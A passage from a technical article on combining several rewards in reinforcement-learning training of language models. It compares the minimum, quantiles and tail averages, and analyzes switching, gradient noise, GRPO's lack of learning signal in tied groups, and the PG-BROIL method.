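for every $t$, so it gives the policy no reason to move towards the optimum. Park and colleagues show the same problem with their two lopsided actions: under the balancing weights, one half each, always taking the same action scores as well as mixing the two equally. To recover a nearly equal mixture, they add an entropy bonus, a reward for keeping the choice of action random.

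Switching can also continue while the policy improves. For example, adding a second parameter $u$ that raises both rewards gives $J_1 = t + u$ and $J_2 = 1 - 2t + u$. Every step increases $u$ by 0.05, whichever reward is active, while $t$ goes through the same cycle as before. The lowest average stays level on one step of each cycle and rises on the other two.

Averaged over a cycle, this policy moves straight along $u$. The multiple gradient descent algorithm, which Lin and colleagues describe, finds such a direction by computing every objective's gradient and taking their shortest weighted average. Here the gradients are (1, 1) and (−2, 1), and their shortest weighted average is (0, 1), with weights 2/3 and 1/3. Calculating all the gradients takes a lot of compute for a large model. Switching needs only one gradient per step and moves in the same direction on average, but it zigzags.

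### When noise picks the active reward

A training algorithm has to estimate the averages from a batch of responses, and near a tie it will often get their order wrong. Suppose reward 1's true average is 0.02 below reward 2's, the difference between a response's two scores has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the batch contains 256 independent responses. The standard error of the estimated gap is $0.5/\sqrt{256} \approx 0.031$, larger than the gap itself. The probability that reward 2 looks lowest is

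$$\Phi\left(-\frac{0.02}{0.031}\right) \approx \Phi(-0.64) \approx 0.26,$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$.

Even if the policy had stopped changing, the reward measured as lowest would change from one batch to the next nearly 40% of the time. Reducing the error rate from 26% to 5% would take a batch of about 1,700 responses. The real error rate may be higher than 26% because responses to the same prompt are not independent, and a batch of 256 with 64 responses per prompt covers only four prompts.

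The spread of the difference between two rewards depends on their correlation. If each reward has a standard deviation of 0.5 and their correlation is 0.5, the difference also has a standard deviation of 0.5, as assumed above. If the correlation is −0.5, the standard deviation of the difference rises to 0.87 and the error rate rises to about 36%. Rewards that estimate the same quality are usually positively correlated, so part of their noise cancels in the difference. Rewards for conflicting requirements, such as completeness and brevity, may be negatively correlated, and then it takes more responses to tell which average is lower.

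Picking the wrong reward near a tie does little harm, because that reward's average is almost as low. With the same noise and very small steps in the zigzag example, the policy settles where reward 1 looks lowest two thirds of the time, since the upward and downward steps cancel there. This happens when $J_1$ is about 0.013 below $J_2$, at $t \approx 0.329$ instead of 0.333. Noise also makes each reward's chance of being picked change gradually with $t$ around the tie, instead of jumping at one exact value.

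### What researchers have measured

Published counts of switches in the active reward are hard to find. Papers on max-min training usually report final scores or learning curves and describe the switching in words. For example, Chakraborty and colleagues' algorithm picks the worst-off group before every PPO update, which would make switches easy to count, but their main results are scores for the finished models.

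Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task GRPO*, come closest to measuring how the lowest reward changes during training. Their algorithm trains a language model on several tasks at once and gives each task a weight, which rises when the task's average reward is below the current weighted average. In their three-task experiment, they trained Qwen-2.5-3B on Countdown (reaching a target number by arithmetic), Zebra logic puzzles and a text version of ARC, in which the model infers a rule from examples. When they optimized strictly for the worst task, its weight quickly rose to nearly 1 and stayed there until another task became the worst. Countdown got almost no weight after the early steps.

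The ranking of the tasks can also change slowly. In a run with the full method, which also accounts for each task's recent improvement, the model did better on Zebra than on Countdown for about the first 50 steps and worse after that. The algorithm then moved weight towards Zebra. However, both results concern averages over separate tasks and weights that the algorithm learns, so they do not show how often the lowest of several rewards changes when all of them score the same responses.

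Liu and colleagues trained one image classifier on data from ten simulated clients, each with its own kind of images, and updated it only on the worst client at each step. As training switched between clients, the learning curves oscillated and improved slowly, and the results were worse when each client had only some of the image classes. Because each step uses only one of the ten clients, most clients go many steps without a direct update. But the same method did well on seven small synthetic problems, so updating only on the worst objective doesn't always work poorly.

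Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026), in *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, warn that the subgradient can "jump" when the worst objective changes and make training unstable. As an example, they cite a plot by Lin and colleagues in which the optimizer oscillates on its way to an equal trade-off between two objectives. The plot is good evidence that oscillation slows an optimizer down, but it comes from a small test problem and gives little indication of how often the worst objective would change when training a large policy.

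A calculation in *First-Order Softmax Weighted Switching Gradient Method for Distributed Stochastic Minimax Optimization* (2026) has constant switching and no instability. The task is to minimize the larger of $w$ and $-w$, and the method gives both objectives some weight, so each step has the form

$$w \leftarrow w - \tanh(c\,w).$$

When $c = 1.5$ and $w$ starts at 0.4, its next three values are about −0.14, 0.07 and −0.03. Which objective is larger switches at every step, yet $w$ converges to the optimum at 0. The steps shrink as the two objectives become nearly equal because their gradients increasingly cancel. If the method followed only the larger objective with a fixed step size, $w$ would usually keep crossing zero.

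Some papers report learned weights, which are a rough guide to how often each reward would be active. Park and colleagues trained a traffic-light controller with one reward for each of four roads, and more cars arrived from the north and south. The learned weights averaged 0.43 for north, 0.30 for south, 0.15 for east and 0.12 for west. By the argument from the zigzag example, an algorithm that always trained on the worst road would probably pick north on about 43% of steps. Training with the learned weights made the four returns fairly equal, with a standard deviation of about 175, compared with 937 for training on the average reward.

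### What to log and how to read it

For the minimum of averages, it is useful to log each reward's active share over a window of perhaps 50 or 100 steps, the number of switches per step, and the gap between the two lowest averages. The gap should be logged with its standard error, since a switch means little when the gap is smaller than the noise. All of these should be computed from the raw rewards, not the GRPO objective. Ramesh and colleagues point out that this objective can be zero both when every response is right and when every response is wrong, so it can't be used to identify the worst task.

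For the per-response minimum, the main quantity is the share of responses on which each reward is the lowest. Estimates of this share are noisy. If the true share is 30%, an estimate from 256 independent responses has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Pass-or-fail checks often tie, so the way ties are recorded also matters. If a response fails both the safety check and the format check, many implementations record only the one that comes first in the list, which exaggerates that check's share. It is better to split the tie equally and to keep a separate count of responses that pass every check.

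Sometimes one reward is active almost all the time. If its average is rising and its gap to the other rewards is closing, training is working on the hardest requirement. If the average is flat, a short run on that reward alone can help explain why. If the reward rises in that run, something in the combined setup is holding it back. If it doesn't, it may have reached its limit, or the policy may be getting no useful signal from it. A gap much larger than the normal spread of the scores suggests a scale offset. A single hard reward can also dominate training. In a nine-task experiment, Ramesh and colleagues found that putting more emphasis on the worst task concentrated the gains on the hardest Zebra puzzles and lowered average accuracy.

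The zigzag example predicts steady alternation with a small gap near a tie, and the active shares then approximate the balancing weights. The lowest average, smoothed over the same window, shows whether the policy is still making progress. If it keeps rising, the policy is improving both rewards as it alternates between them. If it has been flat for a long time, the rewards probably conflict, and more training of the same kind is unlikely to help.

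Wide swings are a concern when the gap repeatedly grows to several times its standard error and the lowest average drops each time. The step size may be too large, or the algorithm may be taking too many gradient steps before rechecking which reward is lowest. Momentum can widen the swings by carrying the policy past the tie in the old direction, and so can reward weights that respond too slowly. Halving the learning rate is a simple test, and in the zigzag example it halves the width of the swings. While the swings remain wide, the quality of the final model depends on when training stops. In the example, the minimum is 0.30 at two points of the cycle and 0.25 at the third, so it is safer to compare several late checkpoints on a fixed set of prompts than to keep the last one.

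## Gradient variance and missing learning signal

Even with the right objective and well-matched scales, a training algorithm learns from a limited number of noisy scores, and taking the minimum makes this harder in two ways. When scores are continuous, such as those from reward models, the lowest of several noisy scores varies more than their mean. With pass-or-fail checks, the minimum is often the same for every response in a group, so the algorithm learns nothing from that group.

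### Noise in the lowest of five scores

Suppose five reward models score one response whose true quality is 0, and each score contains independent, normally distributed noise with variance 1. The mean of the five scores has variance 1/5. The minimum has the density

$$f(x) = 5\,\varphi(x)\,[1-\Phi(x)]^4,$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi(x)$ is the share of the distribution below $x$. Any of the five scores can be the lowest, which gives the factor 5, and the other four must all lie above it. Integrating gives the minimum an average of −1.16 and an average square of 1.80, so its variance is $1.80 - 1.16^2 \approx 0.45$, more than twice that of the mean.

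The noise in different reward models is rarely independent. We can model a correlation of $\rho$ between every pair of scores by writing the noise in score $i$ as $\sqrt{\rho}\,Z + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,e_i$, where all the models share $Z$ and each has its own $e_i$. The shared part adds the same amount to all five scores, so it adds that amount to their mean, minimum or any quantile. An aggregate with variance $V$ under independent noise therefore has variance $\rho + (1-\rho)V$ under correlated noise, and its bias is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$.

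| Aggregate of five scores | Variance, independent | Average, independent | Variance, correlation 0.5 | Average, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.20 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Median | 0.29 | 0 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Second lowest | 0.31 | −0.50 | 0.66 | −0.35 |
| Minimum | 0.45 | −1.16 | 0.72 | −0.82 |

The variance of a tail average lies between those of the mean and the minimum. At a correlation of 0.5, the minimum has only about a fifth more variance than the mean, mostly because the correlation triples the variance of the mean. Going from five reward models with independent scores to twenty cuts the variance of the mean from 0.20 to 0.05, but that of the minimum only from 0.45 to 0.28. It also lowers the minimum's average further, to −1.87.

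The downward bias is harmless if it is the same for every response, because the baseline removes it. This is roughly true when several models estimate the same quality and disagree equally about every response. If they disagree more about some responses, taking the minimum lowers the rewards for those responses further, which is part of the reason for using the minimum with an ensemble.

The bias can reverse a ranking when two responses' scores are spread differently across the requirements. Suppose response P has a true score of 2 on all five requirements, while response Q has a true score of 1 on one of them and 6 on the other four. P has the higher true minimum. But with the same independent noise, P's measured minimum averages 2 − 1.16 = 0.84, while Q's averages about 1.00 because its four high scores are almost never the lowest measured score. Averaging over a larger batch reduces the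 variance but not the bias, so it makes the wrong ranking more likely.

### From noisy scores to noisy gradients

Write $s = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, so that one response contributes $(r-b)\,s$ to the policy gradient. Split the reward into a true part $m$ and noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and let the baseline absorb the noise's average. The expected squared length of the contribution is

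$$\mathbb{E}\left[(m-b)^2\,\|s\|^2\right] + \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\|s\|^2\right].$$

The second term is the extra variance from noisy scoring, and averaging over $N$ independent responses divides it by $N$. Whether a scorer would repeat the same error next time doesn't matter for a single update on distinct responses, but it matters over many updates because a policy can learn to exploit an error that repeats.

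The extra noise matters more when the true scores of the responses differ less. If the length of $s$ is unrelated to the reward, the variance of the gradient estimate is roughly proportional to $v + \sigma^2$, where $v$ is the variance of the true scores. For $v = 1$, this sum is 1.20 with the mean and 1.45 with the minimum, so the minimum needs about 21% more responses for the same precision. Later in training, the responses to a prompt may have become much more alike. For $v = 0.1$, the sums are 0.30 and 0.55, and the minimum needs about 82% more responses. If the scorers have a correlation of 0.5, the minimum needs 8% more responses for $v = 1$ and 18% more for $v = 0.1$. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, doesn't help, because it rescales the noise and the real differences by the same factor.

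### When every check must pass

Suppose the policy meets each of three independent pass-or-fail criteria 30% of the time. Then only $0.3^3 = 2.7\%$ of responses pass all three, so their minimum reward is 1.

GRPO learns nothing from a tied group, in which every response fails or every response succeeds. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, give the probability of such a tie. For a group of $G$ responses that each succeed with probability $P$, it is

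$$P^G + (1-P)^G.$$

For $G = 8$ and $P = 0.027$, all eight responses tie under the minimum in about 80% of groups, so only about 20% of groups contain any signal. Under the mean of the same three checks, all eight would tie in fewer than 0.2% of groups.

About nine out of ten groups with a signal contain exactly one success. *AdaC-GRPO* (2026), which trains models on visual Sudoku puzzles, notes that a lone success in a group of $G$ responses gets an advantage of $\sqrt{G-1}$. In a group of eight, that is about 2.6, while each failure gets −0.38. The whole update for that prompt then depends on one response. If the checks wrongly pass 1% of the responses that should fail, about a quarter of apparent successes are false, and they get the same advantage as real ones.

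*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) derives the success rate below which most groups have no learning signal. For groups of eight, this is about 8.3%. If the criteria are independent and equally difficult, the policy reaches that rate by meeting each criterion 44% of the time when there are three, 61% when there are five and 78% when there are ten.

Real criteria are seldom independent. If the three criteria always passed or failed together, 30% of responses would succeed and 94% of groups would have a signal. Conflicting criteria push the success rate below 2.7%. The share of groups with a signal also depends on how success varies between prompts. If the policy succeeded 27% of the time on a tenth of the prompts and never on the others, the average would still be 2.7%, but only about 9% of groups would have a signal.

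An extreme case is a reward that requires every token of a sequence to be right. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) tests such a reward with groups of eight and reports that GRPO's error rate was 14.5% on sequences of length 7 and 50.4% on the longest ones. The paper attributes the difficulty to the scarcity of successes, not to gradient variance.

### The incentive to improve one criterion

Let $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ be the pass rates of three independent criteria. The success rate is $J = p_1 p_2 p_3$, and its slope with respect to the first pass rate is

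$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial p_1} = p_2\,p_3,$$

which is $0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.09$ in the example. Under the mean, the slope is always 1/3. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) derives the same product for medical checklists in which all the criteria in a group must hold. Improving one criterion thus pays only to the extent that the policy already meets the others.

| Pass rates | Success rate | Incentive for each criterion | Groups of eight with a signal |
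|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 8.1% | 0.09, 0.09, 0.81 | 49% |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 2.7% | 0.09, 0.09, 0.09 | 20% |
| 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.9% | 0.01, 0.09, 0.09 | 7% |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.8% |

Training on the minimum concentrates the incentive on the weak criterion when there is only one, as a designer wants, but when two or more are weak, each reduces the incentive to improve the others.

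The stall becomes clearer if the policy controls each pass rate through its own parameter $\theta_i$, with $p_i = \sigma(\theta_i)$. Then

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_i} = J\,(1-p_i),$$

so the speed of learning is proportional to the current success rate. If all three pass rates were 10% instead of 30%, the gradient would be 21 times smaller.

GRPO offsets part of this by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, which *Goldilocks RL* (2026) gives as $\sqrt{P(1-P)}$ for a pass-or-fail reward. At a success rate of 2.7%, this multiplies the incentive by about 6.2 in a very large group. But with groups of eight, the rewards in most groups are all equal, and the average multiplier is only about 2.5. The multiplier approaches $\sqrt{7} \approx 2.6$ as successes become rarer, so it can't make up for a success rate close to zero.

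The product formula predicts that a policy will finish nearly complete groups of criteria first. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that groups missing only one criterion were the most likely to be completed by the end of training. But the same was true under an ordinary weighted sum, so this pattern is not evidence for the formula. Criteria that are nearly met may simply be easier.

### How many groups have a signal in practice

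*SCOPE-RL* (2026) defines the quantity to measure as the share of prompts for which rewards differ within a group. Published figures for this share vary widely, partly because they come from different kinds of sparse rewards.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeLift*, provide the closest measurement for a true minimum. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model to repair software, with a sparse reward equal to the product of all the test results. Their dense reward instead gives partial credit, with more weight on tests that fewer of the group's patches (proposed code changes) pass. In one version of the medical training in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a judge gives a single verdict on a whole checklist. This works like a minimum, although the judge does not score the criteria separately.

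Two other measurements concern sparse rewards that are not minimums. Bansal and colleagues trained a small model to rewrite search queries, with a reward that depends on whether a passage containing the answer appears near the top of the results. *EP-GRPO* (2026) analyzed a standard run on mathematics problems with one reward for correctness. All four measurements used groups of eight.

| Source | Sparse reward | A minimum? | Signal, sparse reward | Signal, dense reward |
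|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | All tests pass | Yes | 47.9% | 75.1% |
| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* | One verdict on the checklist | In effect | 34–37% | – |
| Bansal and colleagues | Answer near the top of the results | No | 6.5% | 41–45% |
| *EP-GRPO* | Correct answer | No | 41.2% | – |

Xu and colleagues scored the same patches under both rewards and got 48.1% and 75.0%, so the gap comes from the rewards, not from differences between the trained policies.

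The lowest figure in the table, 18.3%, is the easiest to misread. It is the share of Bansal and colleagues' groups that failed completely, so about three quarters must have succeeded completely. An all-success tie means the policy has nothing left to learn from the reward on that prompt, whereas an all-fail tie means it can't start learning. In the *EP-GRPO* run, the share of ties rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late, and some of that rise may come from problems the model had learned to solve every time.

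*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, advises developers to log the share of tied groups from the first step, because learning can stop while other metrics look healthy. All-fail and all-pass ties are worth logging separately. *EP-GRPO* also points out that in a tied group only the KL penalty still acts on the policy, so a run with little signal may show little reward hacking because the policy has learned little.

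### When partial credit leads the wrong way

A dense reward produces more signal, but the signal may point towards responses that are only partly right. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyze a simplified policy in which each response has its own logit, the number that determines its probability. Under policy gradient training, a response's logit changes at the rate

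$$\pi(y)\,\left(r(y) - \bar r\right),$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward. Suppose a policy gives a partly right response 30% of the time, a fully right one 1% of the time, and wrong ones otherwise. If the partly right response earns 0.5, the average reward is 0.16. Its logit then rises at a rate of 0.30 × 0.34 = 0.102, while that of the fully right response rises at 0.01 × 0.84 = 0.008. Probability therefore flows mainly to the partly right response. If it earns 0 instead, its logit falls slightly and the fully right response's logit is the only one to rise.

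Shang and colleagues prove that the resulting delay can be arbitrarily long if the best response starts out rare enough. They also trained Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with two constraints, giving either half a point for each constraint met or one point only for meeting both. When one constraint was much easier at the start, the model sometimes learned only that one with half points, but learned both with the all-or-nothing reward. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. In some cases, though, the model learned both constraints quickly with half points, and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

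Other results are just as mixed. *AdaC-GRPO* found that partial credit for Sudoku reinforced solutions that satisfied local constraints but broke global ones. Bansal and colleagues used a dense reward based only on retrieval, which raised the share of groups with a signal to 41.4%, but the trained model's rewritten questions retrieved the answer in the top three results no more often than the original questions did (71.9% in both cases). The rate rose to about 74% only after they added a rubric based on expert judgments. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), however, found that a driving policy trained directly on a composite score with hard constraints did worse than one trained with soft constraints, which still gave useful gradients when the policy met only some of the requirements.

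A developer can use the share of groups with a signal to judge whether training can make progress, but not whether that progress is in the right direction. The strict minimum may be the better choice despite its many ties if the policy sometimes succeeds fully, but it provides no learning signal if the policy never does.

### Collapse near a threshold

A policy can also lose a learning signal it once had. *Zero Collapse* (Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald, 2026) trained policies to bid in repeated auctions. The reward drops to zero at a threshold, as it does with an all-must-pass check, though it is not a minimum of several rewards. The threshold here is the rival's bid. The best bids are just above it, where the policy wins at a good price, so a slightly lower bid can earn nothing.

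The policies started with an average bid of 10, above the winning threshold of 5. In one setting, an actor-critic method (which trains a second network to predict future reward) improved on all three random seeds, then dropped to nearly zero reward and stayed there for the rest of training. An update had moved most of the bids below the threshold. After that, nearly every sampled episode earned zero, and the policy had almost no winning bids to learn from.

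This can happen even though the expected reward is a smooth function of the policy's parameters, because each update has a finite size and relies on a limited sample. A language model could face a similar edge at a length limit if longer answers are more often correct but fail as soon as they exceed the limit.

Limiting the size of each update kept the simpler policy gradient method at a high reward on every seed, although some actor-critic runs still collapsed. A baseline made training more stable near the threshold, but it did not reliably help the policy recover once it stopped sampling winning bids.

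Training on dense rewards can collapse too. When Xu and colleagues used the plain share of tests passed as the reward, performance fell early in training. Most tests check that existing features still work, so the average penalty for breaking something was 3.7 times the average reward for making progress. The model became too cautious, and patches that left the pass rate unchanged received 58% of the positive advantage.

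### Remedies that keep the minimum

**Larger groups.** A larger group is more likely to contain a success. The table uses the 2.7% success rate from the example.

| Group size | Groups with a signal | Groups with a signal per 1,000 responses | Advantage of a lone success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20% | 25 | 2.6 |
| 16 | 35% | 22 | 3.9 |
| 32 | 58% | 18 | 5.6 |
| 64 | 83% | 13 | 7.9 |

Larger groups help mainly because they involve generating more responses, which takes proportionally more compute. A thousand responses contain 27 successes on average, however they are grouped, and larger groups spread those successes over fewer prompts. Another option is to discard tied groups and generate new ones until enough have a learning signal. In the example, this takes about 41 responses for each usable group of eight.

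**Training can start with easier prompts.** *Learning on the Job* (2025) shows that for large groups the average size of the advantage is greatest at a success rate $P$ of 50%. It is proportional to $\sqrt{P(1-P)}$, so at 2.7% it is only about a third as large. With three equally difficult criteria, a 50% success rate means meeting each one 79% of the time. *AdaC-GRPO* estimates the policy's accuracy during training and postpones prompts that are still too hard. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues for moving hard prompts into a range where some responses succeed.

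The drawbacks are that someone has to estimate and keep updating the success rates, and that the policy sees the hard prompts later. A risk specific to the minimum is that a prompt may look easy because it doesn't test the requirement that the policy neglects. Designers can instead introduce the requirements gradually. With two of the three criteria, 9% of responses succeed and 53% of groups have a signal, but the policy may get worse at the third criterion while it is left out. Starting with partial credit and then switching to the strict reward seems less promising, since Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found no clear advantage from it in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*.

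*Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) standardizes each criterion across the group before averaging. Standardizing can also come before a minimum. Suppose four responses all fail criterion C, three of them pass A, and two of those three also pass B. The raw minimum is 0 for all four. After standardizing, a failure on A scores −1.73, a failure on B scores −1, and C scores 0 for every response because they all have the same raw score. The minimum is then 0 for the two responses that pass both A and B, −1 for the one that passes only A, and −1.73 for the one that fails all three.

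Standardizing each reward within a group breaks the tie, but it also discards the absolute level of each score, so the policy no longer optimizes the strict objective. It gets credit for passing A and B even though no response passes every criterion. Per-reward baselines are therefore a form of partial credit and carry the same risk of rewarding the easier criteria.

**Breaking ties with a judge.** *ConRub-Med* (2026) leaves the rewards unchanged and acts only on tied groups. It divides the eight responses in each tied group into four pairs, and a judge compares each pair in both orders. If the two verdicts agree, the winner gets an advantage of +1 and the loser −1. This takes eight more comparisons per group. The judge also becomes another scorer whose errors the policy can exploit.

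If no response in the group meets a requirement, changing the advantages can't teach the policy to meet it. Huang and colleagues use a description of the missing skill to steer half of the responses towards it, then correct the update for the altered sampling. Steering requires three sets of next-token probabilities from the model at each step instead of one, and it works only if the model can already produce the missing behavior when prompted.

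## Using a quantile or a tail average instead of the minimum

The minimum is noisy and often tied because a single score decides it. A designer can instead train on the second lowest of five scores, or on the average of the lowest two. These options create very different incentives, because only the average depends on how bad the lowest score is.

### What the second lowest score tolerates

Suppose five reward models estimate the same quality, and each independently overrates 20% of responses and underrates another 20%. The minimum overrates a response only if all five models do, which happens 0.03% of the time, but it underrates a response if at least one model does, which happens 67% of the time. The second lowest score underrates a response only if at least two models do (26%) and overrates it only if at least four do (0.7%). Using it instead of the minimum therefore makes underrating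 less than half as common, but overrating about 20 times as common. If the models tend to overrate the same responses, both aggregates will overrate responses far more often than calculated here.

The second-lowest score also has less variance than the minimum and produces fewer ties. With five pass-or-fail checks, it is 1 if at least four pass. If a policy passes each check independently 30% of the time, the success rate rises from 0.24% under the minimum to 3.1%, and the share of groups of eight with a learning signal rises from 2% to 22%.

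*Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) presents "lower quantile optimization" as one way to combine rewards for language models that should give less conservative policies than the minimum. It describes the quantile level as the fraction of reward functions to include, which fits a tail average better than a single quantile. When using such a method, it helps to check which of the two the code computes.

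### Sacrificing a reward

Compare a response scored −10, 1, 1, 1 and 1 with one that scores 0.9 on all five rewards.

| Aggregate | −10, 1, 1, 1, 1 | Five scores of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.2 | 0.9 |
| Minimum | −10 | 0.9 |
| Second lowest (40% quantile) | 1 | 0.9 |
| Tail average, lowest 40% | −4.5 | 0.9 |

Only the second lowest score favors the first response. Even the mean favors the second, though the designer may have rejected the mean for letting good scores make up for bad ones. A policy trained on the second lowest score can let one reward fall without limit and not be penalized. If that fall brings even a small gain on the other four, training pushes the policy towards it. Using the third lowest score lets the policy do this with two rewards, and so on.

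The policy can sacrifice different rewards on different responses. Suppose a policy must meet three requirements and gives responses scored (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) equally often. The second lowest score is always 1, although every response completely fails one requirement. Each reward averages 0.67, so a log of averages would show three mediocre rewards, with none lower than the others.

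### The tail average

The tail average avoids this because the lowest score is part of it. For $K$ equally weighted scores and a tail share $q$, it can be written as

$$T_q = \max_c \left[\, c - \frac{1}{qK} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \max(0,\, c - r_i) \right].$$

This formula comes from *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2000), which used it to choose investments with a lower risk of large losses. Here $c$ is a trial cutoff, and the sum is the total shortfall of the scores below it. For the scores −10, 1, 1, 1 and 1 with $q = 0.4$, $qK$ is 2. A cutoff of 0 gives $0 - 10/2 = -5$, a cutoff of 1 gives $1 - 11/2 = -4.5$, and a cutoff of 2 gives $2 - 16/2 = -6$. The best cutoff is 1, which is the 40% quantile, and its value of −4.5 is the mean of the two lowest scores, −10 and 1.

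The tail average gives each of the two lowest scores a weight of one half, so raising the −10 to −9 raises the average by 0.5, while the second lowest score stays at 1. With five pass-or-fail checks, the tail average is 1 if all pass, 0.5 if four pass and 0 otherwise. It provides a learning signal in almost exactly as many groups as the second lowest score does, but the policy still gains from passing the fifth check.

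A tail average tolerates a broken scorer less well than a quantile does. If four reward models score a response at 0.8 and a fifth wrongly scores it at 0.1, the second-lowest score is still 0.8, but the average of the two lowest is 0.45. A reward with a much wider scale than the others can also dominate the tail average, as it can the minimum.

### Why a quantile is harder to optimize

The ordinary policy gradient works for a quantile or a tail average, as it does for the minimum, if the algorithm computes the aggregate for each response. The two options differ when the algorithm averages each reward over responses before aggregating.

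Suppose one policy has averages of (1, 1, 0) on three rewards and another has (0, 1, 1). The second lowest average is 1 for both. An equal mix of the two policies has averages of (0.5, 1, 0.5), so its second lowest average is 0.5. The two policies are therefore separate peaks of the objective, and training may stay on whichever it reaches first, even if the other were higher. Maximizing this kind of objective in effect means choosing which rewards to give up, and with 20 rewards and the fifth lowest average as the objective, there are 4,845 possible sets of four.

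The tail average has no such valley. The average of the two lowest rewards is 0.5 for both policies and for the mix, and a mix never scores below the weighted average of its parts' scores. The cutoff in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula is also chosen by maximizing, so an optimizer can search for the cutoff and the policy together.

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) use both properties in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*. When the environment is known and has a limited number of states, they compute the best policy for the tail average with a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. They note that optimizing the quantile instead is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves all large cases efficiently.

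This advantage partly disappears when the policy is a neural network. Wang, Lin and Zhou (2025), in *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions*, study tail averages over uncertain environments, not uncertain rewards. They note that an objective can be well behaved as a function of how often the policy takes each action but still have several peaks as a function of the policy's parameters. For their basic algorithm, they prove only that it approaches a point where the gradient is zero.

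### PG-BROIL: a policy gradient for the tail average

Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, extended the method to neural networks and unknown environments. Their algorithm, PG-BROIL, is for cases where people have shown or ranked examples of good behavior, but many reward functions fit those examples. The rewards are thus several estimates of one quality. The algorithm maximizes

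$$\lambda \cdot \text{mean} + (1 - \lambda) \cdot \text{tail average},$$

where both terms are taken over each reward function's average under the policy. It works as follows:

1. Sample reward functions $r_1, \dots, r_N$ from the posterior, the probability distribution over reward functions given the human examples. Each has a probability $P(r_i)$.
2. Run the current policy, score every run with every reward function, and average the scores to estimate each function's expected return $v_i$.
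3. Find the cutoff $c^*$ by trying each $v_i$ in the tail-average formula and keeping the best.
4. Compute the advantage $A_i$ of each action under each reward function, and combine the advantages into one weight:

$$w = \sum_i P(r_i)\, A_i \left(\lambda + \frac{1-\lambda}{q}\,\mathbf{1}[v_i \le c^*]\right).$$

5. Use $w$ in place of the usual advantage in a policy gradient or PPO update, then return to step 2.

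$\mathbf{1}[v_i \le c^*]$ is 1 for reward functions in the tail and 0 for the others. With five equally likely reward functions, a 40% tail and $\lambda = 0.5$, the two in the tail get a weight of 0.35 each and the other three get 0.10 each. The extra reward functions require more scoring but no additional policy runs.

The formula needs a correction when the tail share doesn't match a whole number of reward functions, because it counts the full probability of the function at the cutoff even when only part of that probability belongs in the tail. In a cart-balancing experiment, Javed and colleagues used seven equally likely reward functions and a 5% tail. The tail term gives the worst function a weight of $(1/7)/0.05 \approx 2.9$ instead of 1, so the objective is more cautious than it should be for a given $\lambda$.

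### What the PG-BROIL experiments found

In a navigation task, the robot could cross a gray region or take a longer path around it. Crossing was slightly better on average but had a 5% chance of incurring a very large penalty. As $\lambda$ fell, the robot went from crossing the region directly to avoiding it almost entirely. At $\lambda = 0$, training was unstable, and the policy did worse on both the mean and the tail average than with $\lambda = 0.2$. Javed and colleagues suspect that the instability comes from the abrupt change in weight when a reward function enters or leaves the tail. But a smooth alternative gave similar results, so this may not be the whole explanation.

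Two other experiments, TrashBot and Reacher, learned the rewards from a few ranked pairs of demonstrations. In TrashBot, a robot should collect trash and stay out of a gray border. A person supplied and ranked the demonstrations, and the resulting preferences also correlated with simply being in the white area inside the border. In Reacher, a robot arm should reach a target. The demonstrations came from a trained agent, were ranked by true reward, and never showed what happens in one region that sometimes lies in the arm's way. The most informative comparison is with Bayesian REX, which samples reward functions in the same way but trains on their mean.

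| Experiment | Measure | PG-BROIL | Bayesian REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrashBot | Pieces of trash collected | 8.4 | 1.6 |
| TrashBot | Steps in the gray border | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Reacher | Steps at the target | 102.0 | 94.5 |
| Reacher | Steps in the unknown region | 1.7 | 13.5 |

In the TrashBot experiment, optimizing the tail average reduced reward hacking. The mean reward function valued being in the white area about as much as collecting trash, so a policy trained on it gained little by collecting any. Many of the sampled functions gave the white area a negative value, so a robot that merely stayed there scored badly under them. The tail average helped because the sampled functions disagreed about the white area. If they had all overvalued it, the tail average would have too.

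In Atari Boxing, PG-BROIL reached an average score of 23.9, and none of the five other methods exceeded 1.7. But the Boxing and Reacher experiments used only three random seeds, and the difference in steps at the Reacher target is small compared with its spread. For TrashBot and Boxing, Javed and colleagues reported results for the best value of $\lambda$ they tried, which favors their method. In a separate TrashBot comparison, PG-BROIL collected 9.2 pieces of trash but spent 2.0 steps in the gray border, so its near-perfect avoidance of the border was not consistent.

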